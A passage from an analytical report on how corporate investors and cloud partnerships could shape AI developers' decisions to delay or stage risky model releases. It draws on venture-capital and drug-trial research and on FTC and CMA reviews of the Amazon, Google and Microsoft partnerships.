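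Environmental technology is a better comparison, because cleaner products benefit people who never buy them. In *Harvesting or nurturing*, Wunder and Maula (2026) tried to distinguish corporate investors' choice of greener start-ups from their influence on green innovation after investing. They found that corporate investors preferred start-ups that were already greener, particularly when the parent company was doing green research itself. After the investment, green innovation rose significantly only if the parent had green expertise or other resources that complemented the start-up's.

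If the same is true of safety, an AI developer's safety research would benefit most from an investor with strong safety research of its own. Google, which owns the AI developer Google DeepMind, might then help Anthropic more than Broadcom could. But withholding a dangerous model means giving up sales, so an investor might be less willing to support it than to support a cleaner battery that a start-up can sell.

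### Patience with failing start-ups

Chemmanur and colleagues argued that corporate money may help invention partly because corporate investors tolerate failure for longer. They measured how long investors kept funding start-ups that eventually failed. The average was 2.62 years for corporate investors and 2.46 for independent ones, a difference of about two months. Adjusting for the investors' experience and specialities increased the difference to between 3.5 and 4.5 months. Companies with more patient investors also filed more patents.

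Corporate investors have reasons to be patient. An independent fund typically has to return its investors' money after about ten years, but a corporate fund has no such deadline. Its managers, who seldom get a share of the profits, are also under less pressure to give up on slow start-ups. A corporate investor can also lose less when a start-up fails. Zhang found that parent companies often cited failed start-ups' patents, bought some of those patents and hired their inventors, especially in fields that were new to the parent.

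Still, two months is a small difference, and it may not reflect patience. Corporate investors tend to back younger companies in earlier funding rounds, and these companies may take longer to fail.

Corporate investors can also stop investing for reasons unrelated to the start-ups they back. In *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital*, Ma studied 381 venture units that US public companies set up between 1980 and 2006. Companies tended to set up these units after their own research had weakened. A fall of one standard deviation in a company's patenting raised its chance of starting a unit that year by about 26%. The median unit invested for only about four years. Parent companies tended to stop when their own research recovered, and the failure of the start-ups they had backed did not explain the timing.

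By Ma's reasoning, Amazon might want less from Anthropic if its own Nova models caught up with Claude. A long compute commitment would keep the two companies working together for a while, but Anthropic could find it harder to raise more money from Amazon just as Amazon became a stronger rival.

An investor's patience could help or harm safety. A patient investor might let an AI developer spend three more months fixing a dangerous model, but it might also keep funding a project that the developer should have abandoned. Researchers can't tell these kinds of patience apart by counting patents, but the results of drug trials can help.

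### Drug companies that keep going

In the US, a new drug must pass through three phases of human trials before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will consider approving it. Phase I usually involves fewer than 30 people and tests mainly for safety. Phase II involves up to a few hundred patients and tests both whether the drug is safe and whether it works. Phase III can involve thousands. After each phase, the company must decide whether to pay for the next one.

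Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 cancer drugs that public companies took into trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared mature companies, which had drugs on the market and many more in development, with early-stage companies, which had no drug on the market and usually only one or two in trials. They suspected that managers of early-stage companies would be too slow to drop their main drug, because they could lose the company or their expertise could become useless.

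Their model starts with a company that considers only its shareholders' profit. It should begin a Phase II trial if

pX − I ≥ A

Here p is the probability that the trial succeeds, X is what the drug would then be worth, I is the cost of the trial, and A is what the company could get for the drug if it stopped now. A manager who gains a private benefit b from keeping the project alive will use a looser rule:

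pX − I + b ≥ A

Guedj and Scharfstein cite an estimate that the average Phase II trial cost $23.5 million. Suppose a successful drug would be worth $200 million and an abandoned one $5 million. Shareholders should then want the trial only if its chance of success is at least 14%. If keeping the project alive is worth $10 million to the manager, the manager will go ahead at any chance above 9%. An executive who chooses among many drugs at a mature company has less reason to favour any one of them.

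Early-stage companies continued more often, and those with at least $30 million in cash continued most often.

| | Mature companies | Early-stage, less cash | Early-stage, more cash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drugs in Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Moved to Phase II within two years | 63 (45%) | 28 (51%) | 31 (76%) |
| Of those, moved to Phase III within three years | 22 (35%) | 7 (25%) | 1 (3%) |

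In the Phase II trials of cash-rich early-stage companies, tumours shrank in about 4% of patients, compared with 12% in mature companies' trials. Guedj and Scharfstein concluded that managers with ample cash were continuing to develop weak drugs. Their results changed little when they allowed for how new each drug's approach was and how large its market was, which suggests that early-stage companies were not simply taking sensible gambles on drugs that would be worth more if they worked. The few drugs that early-stage companies brought to market also sold less, averaging $13 million in their first year against $100 million for mature companies' drugs.

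Reluctance to stop can't explain all of this, though. Only one of the 41 drugs at cash-rich early-stage companies (2%) reached Phase III on time, compared with 22 of 139 (16%) at mature companies. If both groups had started with equally good drugs and the early-stage companies had only failed to weed out the bad ones, they should have got about the same share of good ones through. So their drugs were probably worse to begin with, or they were worse at running trials, or they couldn't pay for Phase III, which cost $86 million on average. *Productivity in Pharmaceutical Biotechnology R&D* (Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira, 2003), a study of more than 900 firms, attributes similar differences between large and small companies to experience.

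The study also measures safety by the share of Phase I patients who had a toxic reaction. Companies seemed somewhat less likely to continue with more toxic drugs, but the estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could have been zero. Cancer drugs are often toxic, and doctors accept more side effects from them than from drugs for minor conditions, so the result is weak evidence that the companies ignored safety.

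### Does a large partner act as a brake?

Many of the early-stage companies had a partner that resembles an AI developer's strategic investor. In a typical alliance, a large drug company pays a small one to develop a drug in return for the right to sell it. About 62% of the early-stage companies' drugs had such an alliance at the time of the Phase I trial. Guedj and Scharfstein found that these drugs moved to Phase II at nearly the same rate as the rest, even though one might expect a partner with decades of experience and its own money at risk to stop weak projects.

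Guedj compared partnership with ownership in a separate paper, *Ownership vs. Contract* (2005). According to Guedj and Scharfstein's summary of an earlier version, large drug companies were more likely to move a drug into Phase II when developing it with an early-stage partner than when developing one alone. Early-stage companies with alliances also continued too readily, and their drugs then failed more often in Phase II. A partner that shares control may find it harder to end a project than an owner, because the small company has its own reasons to continue. If the same is true in AI, an investor with a minority stake and a large contract will restrain a developer less than a parent company that can cancel a model.

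Other research on drug alliances conflicts with this. Danzon and colleagues found that drugs from alliances were more likely to succeed in Phases II and III, particularly when the partner was a large company. This could be because large companies may choose better drugs to license. Success in such studies can also mean only that a drug moved on to the next phase, which could happen because the drug was good or because the partner was unwilling to stop developing it.

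*A Breath of Fresh Air* (Arora and colleagues, 2009) described the evidence on licensed drugs as mixed. It re-examined the issue using more than 3,000 drug projects from 1980 to 1994 and a model that accounted for how companies choose which drugs to test. The paper points out that this choice depends on commercial prospects as well as scientific promise, so a company might drop a good drug because its market is small. Given this disagreement, Guedj's result is a reason to doubt that partners are a reliable check, but it doesn't prove that they make matters worse.

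### How far the drug comparison applies to AI

Anthropic and OpenAI resemble the cash-rich early-stage drug companies in that they have raised enormous sums and depend mainly on one line of products, so their managers have a lot to lose if it stalls. Google is more like a mature drug company, with many other businesses to fall back on. Amazon also has a portfolio, since it owns parts of both developers and builds Nova, but it can't order Anthropic to abandon a model. The comparison with early-stage companies is limited because an AI developer that drops one model can keep selling the previous one, while most of those companies had nothing to sell.

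Cash also affects decisions differently in the two industries. Continuing to develop a drug costs money for years and stopping saves it, which is why Guedj and Scharfstein found that a shortage of cash kept weak drugs out of Phase II. Once an AI developer has trained a model, however, waiting to release it costs money, so a developer with plenty of cash can better afford to delay. The drug results apply better to the earlier decision of whether to pay for training a larger and possibly more dangerous model. Strategic investors could make a developer more willing to train such a model and also better able to wait before releasing it.

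A shortage of money can stop good projects as well as bad ones. Mace (2022), in *The Real Effects of Equity Markets on Innovation*, found that short-term falls in the stock market led listed drug companies to abandon drugs at an early stage. For a listed AI developer, the equivalent might be safety research that won't be useful for several years, which is easier to cut than a model that customers are waiting for. An investor willing to keep funding the developer through a bad year could protect that research.

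The largest difference between drug companies and AI developers is regulation. A drug company can waste its shareholders' money on a weak drug and harm patients in its trials, but it can't sell the drug unless the FDA approves it. Of the drugs that early-stage companies moved quickly into Phase II, the FDA had approved 8.5% by the time of the study, compared with 29% for mature companies. Most of the weak ones never reached pharmacies. US law doesn't require an AI developer to get approval before releasing a model, so if its managers and investors are too reluctant to abandon a model, it can go straight to the public.

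## Studies of corporate-backed firms: disclosure and control

A start-up that wants money from a large technology company has to show enough of what it has made to convince the company to invest, but the company may then learn enough to build the product itself. This disclosure problem is worst when the investor sells something similar, because it can understand what it sees and use it.

The problem continues after the deal is signed. Masulis and Nahata mention a 2002 complaint by CCBN.com, which ran investor communications over the internet. CCBN accused Thomson, its largest investor at the time, of using confidential information from CCBN's board meetings to compete with it. An AI developer's valuable secrets include how it trains its models and what the next one will be able to do. An investor that also rents computers to the developer can pick up clues from the size and timing of the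 developer's orders, even without a contractual right to information.

Most of the evidence below on how start-ups protect themselves comes from which deals they accept and what they give up. None of the studies observes theft directly or covers AI developers.

### Which deals happen

Dushnitsky and Shaver (2009), in *Limitations to interorganizational knowledge acquisition*, studied 1,646 young companies that raised money in the 1990s. Where the law protected inventions weakly, a corporation was less likely to invest in a start-up whose invention was aimed at the corporation's own industry. Where protection was strong, a shared industry made investment more likely. So the corporation with the most to learn from a start-up often can't invest in it unless the law stops the corporation from copying what it learns.

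By that logic, Google's stake in Anthropic is surprising, because Google's Gemini competes with Claude and AI developers protect their training methods largely by keeping them secret. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic needed resources that Google had.

*Swimming with Sharks* (Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt, 2008) examined that kind of need by studying when start-ups took money from a corporation rather than only from safer investors. It covered 701 US technology start-ups and 4,077 funding rounds between 1979 and 2003. One round in five included a corporate investor, and 55% of the start-ups had one at some point. The table shows the change in the probability of a corporate investor when a start-up scored one standard deviation higher on each measure, roughly the distance from an average start-up to one in the top sixth.

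| Characteristic | How the researchers measured it | Change in probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Need for money | Size of the funding round | +10% |
| Need for manufacturing | Fixed assets relative to sales in the industry | +4% |
| Later timing | Number of the funding round | +4% |
| Protection from trade secrets | Survey of research managers in the industry | +2% |
| Protection from patents | The same survey | No clear effect |
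| Need for marketing | Advertising relative to sales in the industry | No clear effect |

The need for money had the most influence on whether start-ups accepted corporate investors. Start-ups were also more willing when they could keep secrets or had waited until their technology was part of a finished product, which is harder to copy or redirect. One venture capitalist told the researchers that a start-up that takes corporate money too early becomes "a development arm for the corporation".

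The result on patents seems to conflict with Dushnitsky and Shaver's. Katila and colleagues suggest that patents make inventions public, so a start-up loses the element of surprise, and that corporations may avoid start-ups whose patents are hard to get around. The two studies also address different questions. Strong patents could make a start-up more willing to deal with a rival while deterring other corporations, and these effects might cancel out in a study that counts all corporate investors together.

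However, waiting and secrecy may not be the start-up's choice. Corporations may prefer older start-ups, which have proved more. The secrecy and patent scores come from a 1994 survey and apply to whole industries, so they can't show how well a particular start-up kept its secrets.

The study's interviews show more directly what corporate investors want. An executive at a chemical company said investing gave the company a view of a new field and more influence over the start-up's work than an ordinary research contract would. Another corporate investor said its venture unit had gained "input into product development". These are only a few interviews, but the investors had little reason to exaggerate their interference.

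Some start-ups wanted to do business with a corporation without taking its investment. One entrepreneur described a large deal in which the start-up let a well-known corporation resell its product but gave it no board seat and refused to let it invest. An AI developer would find this harder, because it needs computers before it has anything to sell, and few companies besides the cloud providers could pay for them.

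### Protection from other investors

A start-up that can't rely on secrecy or timing may still be protected by the independent venture capital funds that back it. Hallen, Katila and Rosenberger (2014), in *How Do Social Defenses Work?*, used nearly the same data to study whether these funds protect start-ups from corporate investors. They scored each fund by how often it had invested alongside other well-connected funds. Sequoia Capital, for example, scores highly. A corporation that mistreats one of Sequoia's start-ups risks losing its place in Sequoia's future deals, and word of its behaviour would travel quickly.

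For a start-up with average protection from secrecy and timing, having a well-connected fund instead of a poorly connected one raised the expected number of corporate investors in the next round by 9%. The increase was 58% for early-stage start-ups and 99% for start-ups in industries that offered little protection for secrets. The average round had only 0.29 corporate investors, so even the large percentage increases were small in absolute terms. Still, the pattern fits the idea that start-ups rely on powerful allies when they have no other defence.

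Corporations may also have been following the well-connected funds, which tend to back better start-ups. Hallen and colleagues adjusted for the number and quality of each start-up's patents, but patents only partly measure how attractive a start-up is. However, selection alone would not obviously explain why the effect was so much larger for start-ups with weak protection.

Funds near the start-up had the opposite effect, which Hallen and colleagues had not expected. Where secrecy was weakest, having a nearby fund instead of a distant one cut the expected number of corporate investors by 59%. They suggest that nearby funds have more influence over founders and steer them towards safer partners.

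A well-connected venture fund can give a start-up only limited protection. In a separate analysis of 11,132 possible pairings of start-ups and corporations, corporations that spent heavily on research were more likely to invest, but having a well-connected fund made no clear difference to whether a start-up paired with one of them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all spend heavily on research. They can also invest billions of dollars in a developer without a venture fund's help, so they probably wouldn't worry much about being excluded from the fund's next deal.

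### What the public learns

So far, disclosure has meant what a start-up tells its investor. Public disclosure is separate, and one can increase while the other decreases. For example, a cloud provider might see an AI developer's plans for its next model a year before anyone else, while the developer may publish less about that model if it fears that other companies will copy it.

Corporate backing may reduce public disclosure. *Strategic Shareholders and IPO Disclosure*, a University of Maryland dissertation, examined venture-backed companies that went public between 1996 and 2014. Those with corporate investors were more likely to redact material information from their prospectuses. According to the dissertation, corporate investors may encourage redaction to protect their own businesses as well as the start-up's. For instance, a prospectus that describes a joint product in detail could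 help both companies' competitors.

Selection could explain some of this. Corporations look for start-ups with valuable technology, and those start-ups have more to hide whoever owns them. They are also more likely to have a large contract with their investor, and such contracts contain prices and targets that companies like to keep private. Anthropic, for example, redacted revenue targets from the contracts it filed, but it would probably want to hide them from competitors even if the other party owned no shares.

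The dissertation covers prospectuses rather than safety reports, and its data end in 2014, well before the large AI investments. Investors read a prospectus for financial information, while the public needs to know which dangers a developer tested for and what it found. A developer could publish alarming test results without revealing how it trained the model. But it might omit details outsiders would need to check the tests, such as how much extra training the testers used to bring out a dangerous ability, because competitors could learn from those details.

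Disclosure to an investor could improve safety even if the public learns nothing. An investor that saw worrying test results could ask the developer to wait. But it could also use what it learned to catch up with the developer's most capable model, which would give the developer a reason to hurry. Which effect is larger depends on the investor's own products and on who inside the investor sees the information.

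### Fewer board seats for rivals

A start-up can also accept a risky investor but limit the investor's power. Masulis and Nahata found that start-ups tend to do this with rivals. They studied 273 pairings of a start-up and a corporate investor, covering 177 start-ups that went public between 1996 and 2001. They classified the investors using a directory of more than 3,000 product codes. An investor counted as a rival if its codes matched the start-up's at the most detailed level, and as a strong or weak complement if they matched only at broader levels.

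| Investor's relation to the start-up | Pairs | Average shareholding | Average number of board seats | Average share of the board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong complement | 46 | 10.5% | 0.61 | 9.1% |
| Weak complement | 95 | 9.6% | 0.54 | 7.5% |
| Rival | 122 | 9.8% | 0.41 | 5.6% |

After adjusting for the size of the shareholding, the timing of the investment and other differences, the gap between rivals and other corporate investors in their share of board seats was about two percentage points. That is small, since one seat on a typical board of seven is 14 points. The statistical evidence for a difference is stronger when rivals are compared with strong complements than with weak ones.

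Founders and managers kept more power when the corporate investors were mainly rivals, holding 31% of board seats, against 25% when the investors were mainly complements. Rivals also paid more for their shares, an average of 49% of the eventual listing price, against 30% for complementary investors. A few very expensive deals account for much of that difference, since the medians were 30% and 25%.

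A rival that invests in a start-up may itself prefer to stay off the board. Directors have a legal duty to act in the start-up's interest, and corporate investors told Katila and colleagues that they often preferred to have no seat so that they could pursue their own interests freely. In such cases, keeping the investor off the board doesn't protect the start-up. Investors without a vote may also still be present for much of the board's discussion. One software entrepreneur liked to keep corporate investors as advisers or observers so that the board could still meet without them.

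Corporate investors can also get power through vetoes. Cumming and Johan (2008), cited by Masulis and Nahata, found that corporate investors were more likely to ask for extra vetoes over some important decisions. A veto over a sale of the company could matter more than one vote in seven.

Masulis and Nahata classed an investor as a rival if the start-up's prospectus named it as a potential competitor, even if it was also a customer or supplier. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would all count as rivals of Anthropic under this rule. The rule makes sense for a study of conflicts of interest, but it doesn't account for how much a cloud provider also gains from sales of Claude.

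### Control when money runs short

A start-up can more easily limit an investor's power if it can afford to refuse the investor's money. Lerner and Merges (1998), in *The Control of Technology Alliances*, tested this idea on agreements in which a biotechnology company did research and a partner, usually a large drug company, paid for it. They started from Aghion and Tirole's theory that each decision should go to whichever side can add the most value by making it, as long as the research company has enough money. A research company that is short of money may have to give up decisions that it would make better than its partner.

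Lerner and Merges examined 200 contracts and found that research companies in better financial health kept more control. They tracked 25 rights, including the right to manufacture the drug, to market it alone and to shelve the project. The relationship held up when they compared only contracts signed in the same year, so stock market booms that gave research companies both more cash and better terms don't fully explain it.

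Their most extreme case was ALZA, which developed new ways of delivering drugs. In January 1978 it had little more than $1 million in the bank and was spending $2 million a month more than it earned. It had nearly used up its bank credit and couldn't sell shares to the public. The Swiss drug company Ciba-Geigy rescued it in exchange for 80% of the votes, eight of the eleven board seats, the right to license and make any ALZA product, and the power to block alliances with anyone else.

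Despite this formal control, ALZA's researchers went around Ciba-Geigy's managers or ignored their instructions, and in November 1981 Ciba-Geigy agreed to end the alliance and sell its shares back. ALZA's lack of money may not have been the only reason for the harsh terms. Its leaders had directed its research poorly in the 1970s, so Ciba-Geigy would have had some reason to want control even if ALZA had been rich.

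ImmuLogic, which was developing allergy drugs, avoided ALZA's position. In early 1991 it worried that a drug company would drag out negotiations until ImmuLogic had almost run out of cash, and then demand concessions. So it sold shares to the public in May and waited until December to sign an alliance. It kept many important rights, including an equal say in planning how to market its drugs in the US.

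A company with money can also give up some income to keep control. Repligen, which had $33 million in cash and similar assets at the end of 1991, allied with Eli Lilly in 1992 to develop a treatment for inflammation after heart attacks. Repligen kept control of manufacturing but accepted a lower royalty than first planned. Lilly, which knew far more about selling drugs, took charge of marketing. This roughly matches what Aghion and Tirole's theory predicts for a research company that isn't desperate for cash.

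An AI developer with $10 billion in cash may still have little bargaining power if every suitable chip for the next year is already sold. Its supplier could then ask for exclusive rights or early access to models, much as Ciba-Geigy did. Safety promises might also suffer if a developer short of computing power agrees to a launch date that leaves little time for testing.

### Predictions for AI developers

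These studies suggest three predictions about AI developers that evidence from contracts and company histories could confirm or contradict.

An investor that sells competing models can be expected to get fewer votes and board seats than another investor with a stake of the same size. Anthropic's use of non-voting shares for its strategic partners is consistent with this, but comparing cloud providers with chip makers such as AMD and Broadcom, which aren't rivals, would be a better test. If the chip makers have no votes in Anthropic either, rivalry can't be the whole explanation, and Anthropic may instead want to limit the influence of all its business partners or avoid trouble with competition authorities.

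*Several competing investors protect independence.* A developer with two or more rival investors should accept fewer restrictions than a developer with one. This prediction has the weakest support of the three, because Hallen and colleagues studied protection by financial investors rather than by other corporations. Katila and colleagues did interview a corporate investor who welcomed a second corporation into its deals so that the start-up wouldn't look like its "vehicle", and found that this reassured founders. In Masulis and Nahata's data, start-ups with more venture investors tended to give corporations a smaller share of board seats.

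However, investors can side with each other. Masulis and Nahata mention three venture capital firms that formed a group with IBM in 2003, which gave IBM a chance to influence start-ups early and gave the firms a closer relationship with IBM. Amazon and Google are less likely to form such a group, but a second cloud provider is little help to a developer when both providers want the same thing, such as an early release. Evidence that developers with several investors delay models more readily would support the prediction more strongly than the start-up studies can.

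A developer is likely to give up more control in contracts it signs when it is short of money or computing power. One test would be to compare the exclusive rights, vetoes and limits on working with other suppliers that the same developer accepted when it was short of either and when it had enough. The comparison would have to allow for age, because Lerner and Merges found that research companies also gave up more rights when their projects were at an early stage, and young companies are often poor. The best evidence would come from an established developer that suddenly ran short, or a young one that raised a lot of money before negotiating with a cloud provider, as ImmuLogic did before negotiating with drug companies. The length of the terms would also matter, because a developer that signed away its right to use other suppliers in a bad year might still be bound when it has plenty of money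 and needs to hold back a dangerous model.

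## What competition authorities found in the contracts

AI developers and cloud providers keep most of their contracts secret, so outsiders can rarely check whether a developer gave up control when it needed money or computing power. Competition authorities in the US and the UK have read many of these contracts, along with the companies' internal documents. They were looking for harm to competition rather than safety risks, but some of the terms they found affect when and how a developer can release a model.

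### How the FTC got its information

The most detailed account is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), by the FTC's technology staff. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI to hand over documents and answer written questions. The agency can do this even when it isn't enforcing a law against anyone. Until September 2024, the companies supplied information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

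The orders included questions about each company's influence over its partner, including over decisions to launch or discontinue products. The answers might have shown whether an investor had ever hurried or delayed a model's launch, but staff published very little of them. To protect trade secrets, staff blacked out names, numbers and whole sentences, and often wrote only that "at least one" partnership had a certain term. Readers therefore can't tell whether the strictest terms all came from one contract or whether each partnership had some of them.

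The study is therefore good evidence that a contract term existed in 2024, but much weaker evidence that anyone used it. Some of the contracts, including Microsoft's with OpenAI, have changed since then.

### Investments that return as cloud spending

Staff collected press reports of how much each cloud provider had invested and how much the developer had promised to spend on that provider's cloud. The amounts are small by 2026 standards.

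| Partnership | Reported investment | Reported cloud commitment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75bn | "Billions" |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8bn | At least $4bn, not counting any commitment that came with the last $4bn of investment |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55bn | At least $3bn |

Anthropic had promised to spend more on Google's cloud than Google had invested in Anthropic. This kind of arrangement limits how much the investor can lose. One cloud provider wrote internally that if its partner defaulted, it could resell the computers or use them itself.

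The documents give more evidence that the investments helped produce the cloud contracts. FTC staff found internal documents suggesting that more than one company saw the investments and contracts as linked. One provider listed a large cloud commitment as its first reason for the partnership. At least one company had said publicly that the two were separate and that different teams had negotiated them.

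Cloud providers also received a share of revenue in more than one partnership. According to press reports that staff cited, this could include revenue from the developer's own direct sales. A revenue share gives an investor more to lose from a delay. In the earlier example with invented numbers, an investor with a take-or-pay contract accepted a two-month delay because the delay cost it $64 million and was worth $128 million to it. If the developer also paid that investor $50 million a month from sales of the new model, the delay would cost the investor another $100 million in payments. The investor's 14% stake would offset $14 million of that, because the developer would not have to make the payments. The total cost would be $150 million, which is more than the $128 million the delay was worth, so the investor would prefer an immediate release.

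### Advice, advance notice and information

At least one partnership let the cloud provider's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. Staff redacted what those decisions were. They noted that such rights might let a provider influence a developer, but that companies differed in how much they had used them.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published a little more about who held these rights. Amazon could consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues and raise concerns about them, according to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* adds that Amazon had a right to hear first about any possible change of control at Anthropic, so that it could make a counteroffer. Google had similar consultation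 rights, which came from a side letter first signed in October 2022, according to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). The CMA learned of Google's rights only in April 2024, while looking into Amazon's.

A right to be consulted is weaker than a veto, but it can give an investor influence early in a decision. Suppose a developer plans to hold back a model for three months and has to tell its investor first. The investor can object before the developer announces the plan, when it is easiest to reverse. The investor could also help by sharing evidence of misuse it has seen on its own cloud. Neither authority published an example of an investor doing either of these things.

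The cloud providers also learned a lot about their partners' businesses. At least one could see how many customers used the developer's own service, and one tracked the developer's weekly revenue. At least one partnership contract required the developer to share financial and performance data.

Multiple partnerships also gave providers access to models, training methods or source code, sometimes with a right to test or commercialise them. At least one partnership allowed the companies to exchange employees, who could spend most of their time working with the other company. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical information. One provider could see the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. One document described a partnership as a "bridge" until the provider's own model was competitive.

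The research on start-ups has only indirect evidence of the danger of disclosure, from the deals that start-ups accepted or avoided. The FTC's documents show this danger much more directly, although the developers had agreed to share at least some of what the providers learned. But sharing could also help safety, because engineers who move between companies can spread good security practices and better ways of testing models.

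An investor's right to commercialise a developer's technology could also undermine the developer's decision not to release something. Microsoft had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Both companies could build products from it independently, subject to restrictions that the CMA mostly redacted. If those restrictions were loose, Microsoft could have sold a technology that OpenAI had judged too risky to sell. The licence did exclude some technology, including some related to artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches human abilities in all areas).

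### How a parity clause affects a cautious release

The term most relevant to safety is the parity clause. FTC staff found that at least one partnership effectively had one, which kept the developer from launching a new model itself before launching it on the partner's cloud, or reserving a substantially better model for its own customers.

One cloud provider listed the kinds of parity it had sought. It wanted to receive new models and updates at the same time as the developer's own customers, and marked this as its "core ask". It also wanted equal features, prices, marketing and pay for sales staff. These are ordinary commercial aims, since few customers would buy a model through a cloud provider if they could get a newer one from the developer. But a requirement for simultaneous release also applies when the developer has a safety reason to stagger the release.

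The table applies the clause, as FTC staff described it, to several ways of releasing a model that might be dangerous.

| The developer's plan | Does the clause allow it? |
| --- | --- |
| Hold the model back from everyone | Yes |
| Launch on its own service first and on the partner's cloud a month later | No |
| Launch on both at once, with the same limits on who can use it | Yes |
| Offer the full model itself and a much weaker version on the cloud | No |
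| Let a few outside experts test the model before launch | Depends on what counts as a launch |
| Withdraw the model from the cloud but keep selling it directly | Probably not |

So the clause rules out a staged release that starts on the developer's own service, but it doesn't force the developer to release anything.

Suppose a developer worries that its new model could help hackers. It wants to offer the model only on its own service for four weeks, where its staff can investigate suspicious accounts and tighten the safeguards before many more people get access. Under the parity clause, it could launch everywhere on the first day and give up the trial. It could delay the launch for four weeks of further internal testing, but it would lose a month of sales and learn nothing from real users. Or it could run the trial on both services, with the same limits on each.

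Running the trial on both services would preserve most of the benefit if the cloud provider could vet customers and detect misuse as well as the developer can. A partner's cloud may be as safe as the developer's own service. Microsoft, for instance, advertises content filters for the OpenAI models on its cloud. But the developer would have to agree on access limits with a company that earns money from wider access, and changing them might take longer.

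The clause could also delay a launch. If the cloud provider needs two weeks to get a model running, the developer has to wait too, even if it has no safety concerns. A developer that must release on several clouds at the same time has to wait for the slowest one or give them all the model well in advance. But the model then reaches many more customers on the first day, so a flaw that the developer missed can do more damage.

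FTC staff didn't publish the wording of the clause, so the public doesn't know whether it has an exception for safety. They also reported no case in which a developer wanted to launch alone and the clause stopped it. In one partnership the clause might have made little difference, because a company told the FTC that the developer already intended to put its models on cloud platforms ahead of its own service. Even an unused clause can affect planning if a developer never proposes a staged release because it expects its lawyers to object.

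### The commissioners' objections

All five FTC commissioners voted to let staff publish the study, but two objected to part of it. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) welcomed the description of the partnerships but dissented from the section on their possible consequences. He argued that a quick study of three partnerships couldn't support broad conclusions about the industry or even about the partnerships themselves, and told readers to skip that section or read it "with tremendous skepticism". Staff had themselves written that analyzing the effects on competition was beyond the study's scope.

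Ferguson's objection is reasonable, but it does not apply to the contract terms. The parity clause, the consultation rights and the cloud commitments all appear in the part of the report that he welcomed. His objection does apply to the warning that a cloud provider might limit access to computing power. That warning is poor evidence that Amazon would ever cut off Anthropic, because staff were speculating and were worried about developers other than the provider's partner.

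It also applies to the discussion of how hard it is to change suppliers, though staff did offer some facts. OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and a note in its public code suggests that it was still moving in December 2020, 17 months later. If moving usually takes that long, a developer that quarrelled with its main supplier over a delayed model couldn't switch soon enough for a threat to leave to matter. But one note in the code of an old model doesn't show how long OpenAI's most important systems took to move.

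In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) shared Ferguson's concerns and suggested asking in future whether contracts between these companies might contain design requirements that restrict free speech. People concerned about safety usually worry about too little restriction rather than too much, but both concerns depend on whether a cloud provider can use a contract to decide what a developer's model will refuse to do, which the FTC's study didn't determine.

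### The UK test of material influence

The CMA examined the same three partnerships to decide whether it could treat any of them as a merger. UK law recognises three levels of control for this purpose, and doesn't require a company to buy a majority of another's shares. The lowest level is material influence, the ability to significantly affect another company's policy. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine that policy in practice, and the highest is a controlling interest. Policy here means how the company behaves in the market, including its strategy and its ability to set and achieve its commercial goals.

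The CMA can review a deal only if an investor has gained one of these levels or moved to a higher one. The deal must also be large enough, which at the time of the Anthropic decisions meant that either the developer had more than £70 million in UK sales or the two companies together supplied at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. The CMA normally has four months to act after the deal happens or the important facts come out.

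When the CMA assesses whether an investor has material influence over a company, it considers votes, board seats and any other source of power, such as supply contracts or the company's need for money. It can also consider whether the company would avoid some strategies because it expects them to cause conflict with the investor, which would include cases where the investor has made no threat.

The material influence test is relevant to safety because a decision to delay a model for safety reasons would presumably count as part of a developer's commercial policy. But it covers what an investor *could* influence, and an investor can have material influence without ever using it on a safety decision. The test can also miss the financial pressure of a take-or-pay contract, which can exist without any such influence.

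### Three partnerships, three outcomes

The CMA decided that it couldn't review any of the partnerships as a merger, but for different reasons.

| Partnership | Decision | Finding on influence | Why the CMA couldn't review it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon–Anthropic | September 2024 | None reached | Too small in the UK |
| Google–Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence | No material influence |
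| Microsoft–OpenAI | March 2025 | High degree of material influence, but not control | No move up to control, and too late to review the influence gained in 2019 |

In the Amazon case, the CMA found that Anthropic's UK sales were below the threshold and that the two companies didn't reach a 25% share of any product or service. It therefore did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, although Amazon insisted it had none.

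The CMA did reach a decision about Google's investment in Anthropic. Google's shares carried no votes, it had no seat on Anthropic's board, and other investors had the same or similar consultation rights. Anthropic could also get computing power, customers and money elsewhere. The companies were in frequent contact, but mostly about technical matters, and the CMA found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests when setting its commercial policy. The decision is the best evidence so far that a developer can take money from a rival and stay independent of it, because the CMA had read the companies' internal documents as well as their contracts.

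Google lacked influence over Anthropic partly because Anthropic's primary cloud provider was Amazon. Amazon's shares had no votes either, but Amazon may have had more influence than Google because Anthropic would have found it harder to replace.

Microsoft also had few formal rights at OpenAI. It couldn't appoint directors, its vetoes were mostly standard for investors, and it had given up its non-voting observer seat on the board in July 2024. But the CMA found it had considerable influence through its funding, its licence to OpenAI's technology and its supply of computing power, which it could use to put "significant pressure" on OpenAI. In early 2023, for example, OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration didn't go ahead. The CMA's published text doesn't say whether Microsoft blocked it.

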